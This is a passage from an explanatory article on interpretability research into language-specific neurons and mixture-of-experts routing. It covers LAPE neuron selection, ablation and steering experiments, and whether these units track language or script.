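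Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of dense models that seemed dedicated to general properties of a passage, such as its language. For most subjects, though, an analyst would have to collect many neurons with narrower roles and decide what the subject includes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons related to harmful content by reading what makes them fire and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

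## Experts and neurons tied to particular languages

Experts and neurons ought to correspond more clearly to languages than to subjects such as biology. A biology text shares most of its ordinary words with other texts, while nearly every token in a Spanish text belongs to a Spanish word. A model also needs to track the language at every position, because the next word usually has to be in the same language.

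The difference in vocabulary also makes language-specific units hard to interpret. Thai has its own script, so a neuron that fires on Thai letters will look like a Thai neuron even if it has nothing to do with Thai grammar or word meanings.

### Language activation probability entropy

The standard way to find language neurons in dense models is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2, using 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language *k* on which its gating function gave a value above zero. They divided these firing rates *p*ₖ by their sum and calculated the entropy of the result:

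$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

The entropy is 0 if a neuron fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them. The example below uses three languages and four invented neurons.

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Rates after normalising | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
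| A | 2% | 6% | 72% | 0.025, 0.075, 0.9 | 0.38 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.8% | 0.025, 0.075, 0.9 | 0.38 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 |

Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but they also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the minimum was 51.5%. Neuron A would therefore count as a Chinese neuron, but neuron C would not, even though it has the same entropy.

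Neuron D could count as both an English and a French neuron, because its entropy of 0.69 is fairly low compared with the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE treats such shared neurons as specific to each of their languages. Such sharing seems to be common. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, but their counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so the average neuron belonged to 1.5 languages. English had only 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000.

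A language neuron, unlike the narrow topic neurons in the previous section, has to fire on more than half of all tokens in its language. This makes language neurons much closer to what people imagine a "biology neuron" to be.

The selection also depends on which languages and thresholds the analyst chooses. A neuron that fires on both Hindi and Marathi, which share a script, will look specific to Hindi if the sample contains no Marathi. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, list this dependence on the set of languages as a weakness of LAPE. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

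### Switching language neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero, which raised perplexity mainly in that language. They also had GPT-4 rate the largest LLaMA-2 model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows average ratings for four of the languages.

| Neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
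| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model did worst in each language when that language's own neurons were removed, which is good evidence that the neurons are tied to languages in some way. But removing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as removing the French ones did. Many of these neurons may be used for both languages, or for features that the two share. Removing the Chinese neurons also affected Japanese, and vice versa, and about 25% of the two languages' neurons were the same. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the languages, though unrelated, share many written characters.

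One of their examples also suggests that the neurons for Simplified Chinese are tied more to the script than to the language. With those neurons switched off, the model answered a question about climbing Everest partly in English, but much of the rest was still Chinese, in Traditional characters.

Language neurons can also control which language a model writes in. LLaMA-2 often answered questions in the wrong language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the desired language's neurons to its average for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Quality ratings changed much less, and the rating for Vietnamese fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57.

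If the neurons tied to a language held a model's knowledge of it, strengthening them might help the model apply skills learned in English to that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it in other languages, while fixing the neurons of the test language at various values.

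On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, setting Llama's language neurons to their average values changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Training only the language neurons and the attention layers didn't help, and training random neurons gave similar results. A second selection method, based on high activations, picked largely different neurons from LAPE and brought no consistent improvement.

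Mondal and colleagues suspect that language neurons are polysemantic and also perform computations that the task needs. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the neurons may mainly handle a language's written form, so strengthening them wouldn't be expected to improve reasoning. Fixing a neuron at one value also removes the information it normally conveys by varying from token to token.

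They also report that setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity but didn't reduce task performance much. This holds for XNLI but not for their other task, XQuAD, in which the model has to give an answer from a passage. Zeroing Llama's LAPE neurons reduced exact matches on XQuAD from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 56% to 33% in Chinese. XNLI only requires choosing one of three labels, so the contrast fits the idea that these neurons matter more for producing text than for understanding it.

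*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) studies neurons that move hidden states between language-specific spaces and a space of meaning shared across languages. It describes two types of these neurons, one mostly language-specific and the other mostly not. Some neurons were shared across whole language families.

### How routing differs between languages

An early test, *ST-MoE* (2022), found no experts for particular languages in the encoder of a mixture-of-experts model trained on many languages. The router sent English, Japanese, French and Chinese tokens to the same experts. These experts instead handled types of token such as numbers, proper names, or articles and conjunctions. One expert received both "for" and its French equivalent "pour".

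The researchers blamed load balancing, which they applied within groups of usually two to four sequences, each in a single language. They also tried balancing globally, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse. Falke and colleagues later had more success with wider balancing.

*ST-MoE* may also have examined the wrong layers to find language-specific experts. *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022) found language-specific routing in the late decoder layers of translation models, where related languages used similar experts. Routing in the late encoder and early decoder layers differed little between languages.

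Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared English with 12 other languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They used translations of the same passages, so differences in subject can't explain the results. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens and measured how far the averages for English and the other language diverged.

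The divergence was generally high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. This fits the earlier evidence that routing follows the current token in early layers and the predicted token in late ones, since both tokens differ between languages. In the middle layers, the hidden states can reflect the meaning that the translations share.

The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed the pattern only for languages it handles reasonably well, such as French and Chinese. Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't explain why Phi-3.5-MoE sent all languages to the same few experts in its first layer.

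The models scored higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was more like that of English. The correlation between routing divergence from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Similar routing might help a model use what it learned in English, or more training data in a language might lead to both similar routing and higher scores.

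Bandarkar and colleagues also compared routing for general English text with routing for English texts on medicine and maths. The routing differed less than it did between languages, and mainly in the middle layers. This is probably the most direct evidence that language affects routing more than subject does, although the English texts also shared a vocabulary.

The paper also reports that no expert in any of the four models specialised in both a subject and a non-English language. An expert counted as specialised if the share of tokens it was active on was at least 30 percentage points higher in that subject or language than in general English text. In gpt-oss-20b, nine of the 768 experts met this standard for maths and 63 for other languages. If the two groups were unrelated, there would still be about a 46% chance that no expert belonged to both. Finding no overlap in all four models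 is stronger evidence, but the complete separation is less striking than it sounds.

### Removing language experts

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B needs its language experts. For each of ten languages, they listed the 15 most-used experts in each layer. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's routing rates summed across the ten languages. Most exclusive experts were in the early and late layers.

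They then stopped the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers. The table shows the effect on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The last two columns show how consistently the model answered in the language of the question.

| Language | Accuracy, all experts (%) | Early removed | Middle removed | Late removed | Consistency, all experts (%) | Late removed |
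|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Without its late French experts, the model solved the maths problems as well as before but almost never answered consistently in French. Removing other languages' late experts left its French consistency at 87.9% on average. The model evidently uses its late French experts to write French but doesn't need them for the maths. Removing the late Spanish experts hardly affected Spanish, so not every language depends on its own experts in this way.

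The early experts look less specific to one language. Removing Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 20 points, and removing Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy by 12. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, but Qwen3's training data probably contained relatively little of either, so some of these experts may handle unfamiliar text in general. Averages over the other languages hide these drops because accuracy in most of those languages hardly changed.

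Chen and colleagues take the small effect of removing middle experts as causal evidence that the middle layers are language-agnostic. The test can't really show this, because those layers had far fewer exclusive experts to remove. Removing the same number of experts from each part of the model would be a fairer test.

### Steering the router towards English

Both groups also tried to improve performance in other languages by changing the router in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that were especially active on maths problems in English and raised the router's scores for them on problems in other languages. On MGSM, average accuracy outside English rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The same method with medical experts raised results on medical exam questions by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

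These gains are small, and the researchers tuned the method separately for each model. Results also varied by language. In gpt-oss-20b, Swahili gained 9.6 points while Chinese lost 2.8. Still, the averages rose in all three models on both tests. The choice of layers matters, since intervening in slightly different ones made performance worse.

English maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all three models. This makes sense if the models already use these experts about as much as they should in English. The drops also give some reason to doubt that strengthening maths experts generally improves maths, a conclusion that Do and colleagues' experiments might suggest.

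Chen and colleagues instead boosted shared experts in proportion to how strongly each was associated with English or Chinese. Steering towards English raised average accuracy on a maths test in six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. These results are for the best steering strength they tried. Most of the gain from steering towards English came from Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. The other five languages gained 0.8 points on average.

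They argue that steering works best between related languages, citing as one example that Japanese gained from Chinese but not from English. However, the gain was only 0.8 points, which is probably a single question, since every score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.8. German is closely related to English, yet it gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese.

### How much of a Spanish expert's work is Spanish

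An expert that Chen and colleagues call exclusive to Spanish may process mostly tokens from other languages. Suppose the router sends it 50% of Spanish tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the nine other languages. Spanish then accounts for 53% of its summed routing rates, well above the 40% threshold for exclusivity. But if the model processes text that is 90% English, 2% Spanish and 8% other languages, only 17% of the expert's tokens will be Spanish, and 76% will be English.

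LAPE has the same problem, since it also gives every language equal weight. LLaMA-2's training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Spanish. In such a mix, a neuron that fired on 60% of Spanish tokens and only 1% of English tokens would still fire on more than eleven times as many English tokens as Spanish ones.

This is a serious objection to calling a unit "exclusive", and to any label meant to describe what a unit mostly does. It is weaker against the claim that Spanish depends on the unit, because the unit may matter little for the other text it processes.

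The removal tests mostly support this second claim for late experts. When Chen and colleagues removed the late French experts, average accuracy in the other languages fell by only 0.6 points, so those experts are largely unnecessary for other languages on these problems. The tests don't support the claim for the early Bengali and Swahili experts, because each group clearly matters for the other language.

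### Language, script and vocabulary

Even a unit that passes a removal test may be tied to a script rather than a language. To separate the two, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used software to convert text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into the Latin alphabet. They then applied LAPE to dense Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, separately for the original and the romanised text.

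The two lists typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, though they should have been similar if LAPE found neurons for Hindi as a language. The romanised text also shared almost no language neurons with English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different list. Sparse-autoencoder features gave the same result. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it doesn't seem to explain the difference.

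Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the words and script, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the lists before and after shuffling often had a similarity above 0.7. Most of these units therefore seem to respond to which tokens appear, and little to how the language combines them.

However, comparing lists probably exaggerates the effect of script. If the minimum firing rate is 51%, a neuron that fires on 52% of tokens in Hindi script and 50% of romanised tokens will appear on only one list, although its behaviour has barely changed. Measuring how often the original Hindi neurons fire on romanised Hindi would avoid this problem. Automatic romanisation can also produce spellings that people rarely use, so the models may have seen few examples of them.

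Some neurons appear on both lists, and these were the best at predicting a language's ancestry, grammar and sound system. They are better candidates for true language neurons, but the models didn't seem to depend on them much. In the smallest Llama model, replacing their activations on Hindi text with average values from English raised perplexity by only 5%. Doing the same to neurons found only with the original script made the model switch to fluent English.

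Verma and colleagues conclude that neurons unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generating text. Their word-order results support this. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that survived shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for those that didn't. Their script results suggest the opposite, since the neurons tied to the original script had a much larger effect than those that weren't.

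Routing in mixture-of-experts models may depend less on script, at least in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that romanised and standard Arabic had much more similar routing there than unrelated languages did. Their measure covers all the experts rather than a selected few, which could also explain part of the difference from Verma and colleagues' results.

In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues found similar routing for languages that belong to the same family or have similar writing systems. Russian and Ukrainian do both, so either family or script could explain their similar routing. Chinese and Japanese share characters but belong to different families, so their similar routing suggests an effect of script or vocabulary.

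Hindi and Urdu would make a good test in the opposite direction, since they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. Researchers could also use code-switched text, which changes language within a sentence. If an expert handles Spanish as a language, the router should start choosing it when an English sentence switches to Spanish, even at a word like "animal" or "hospital" that is spelled the same in both languages.
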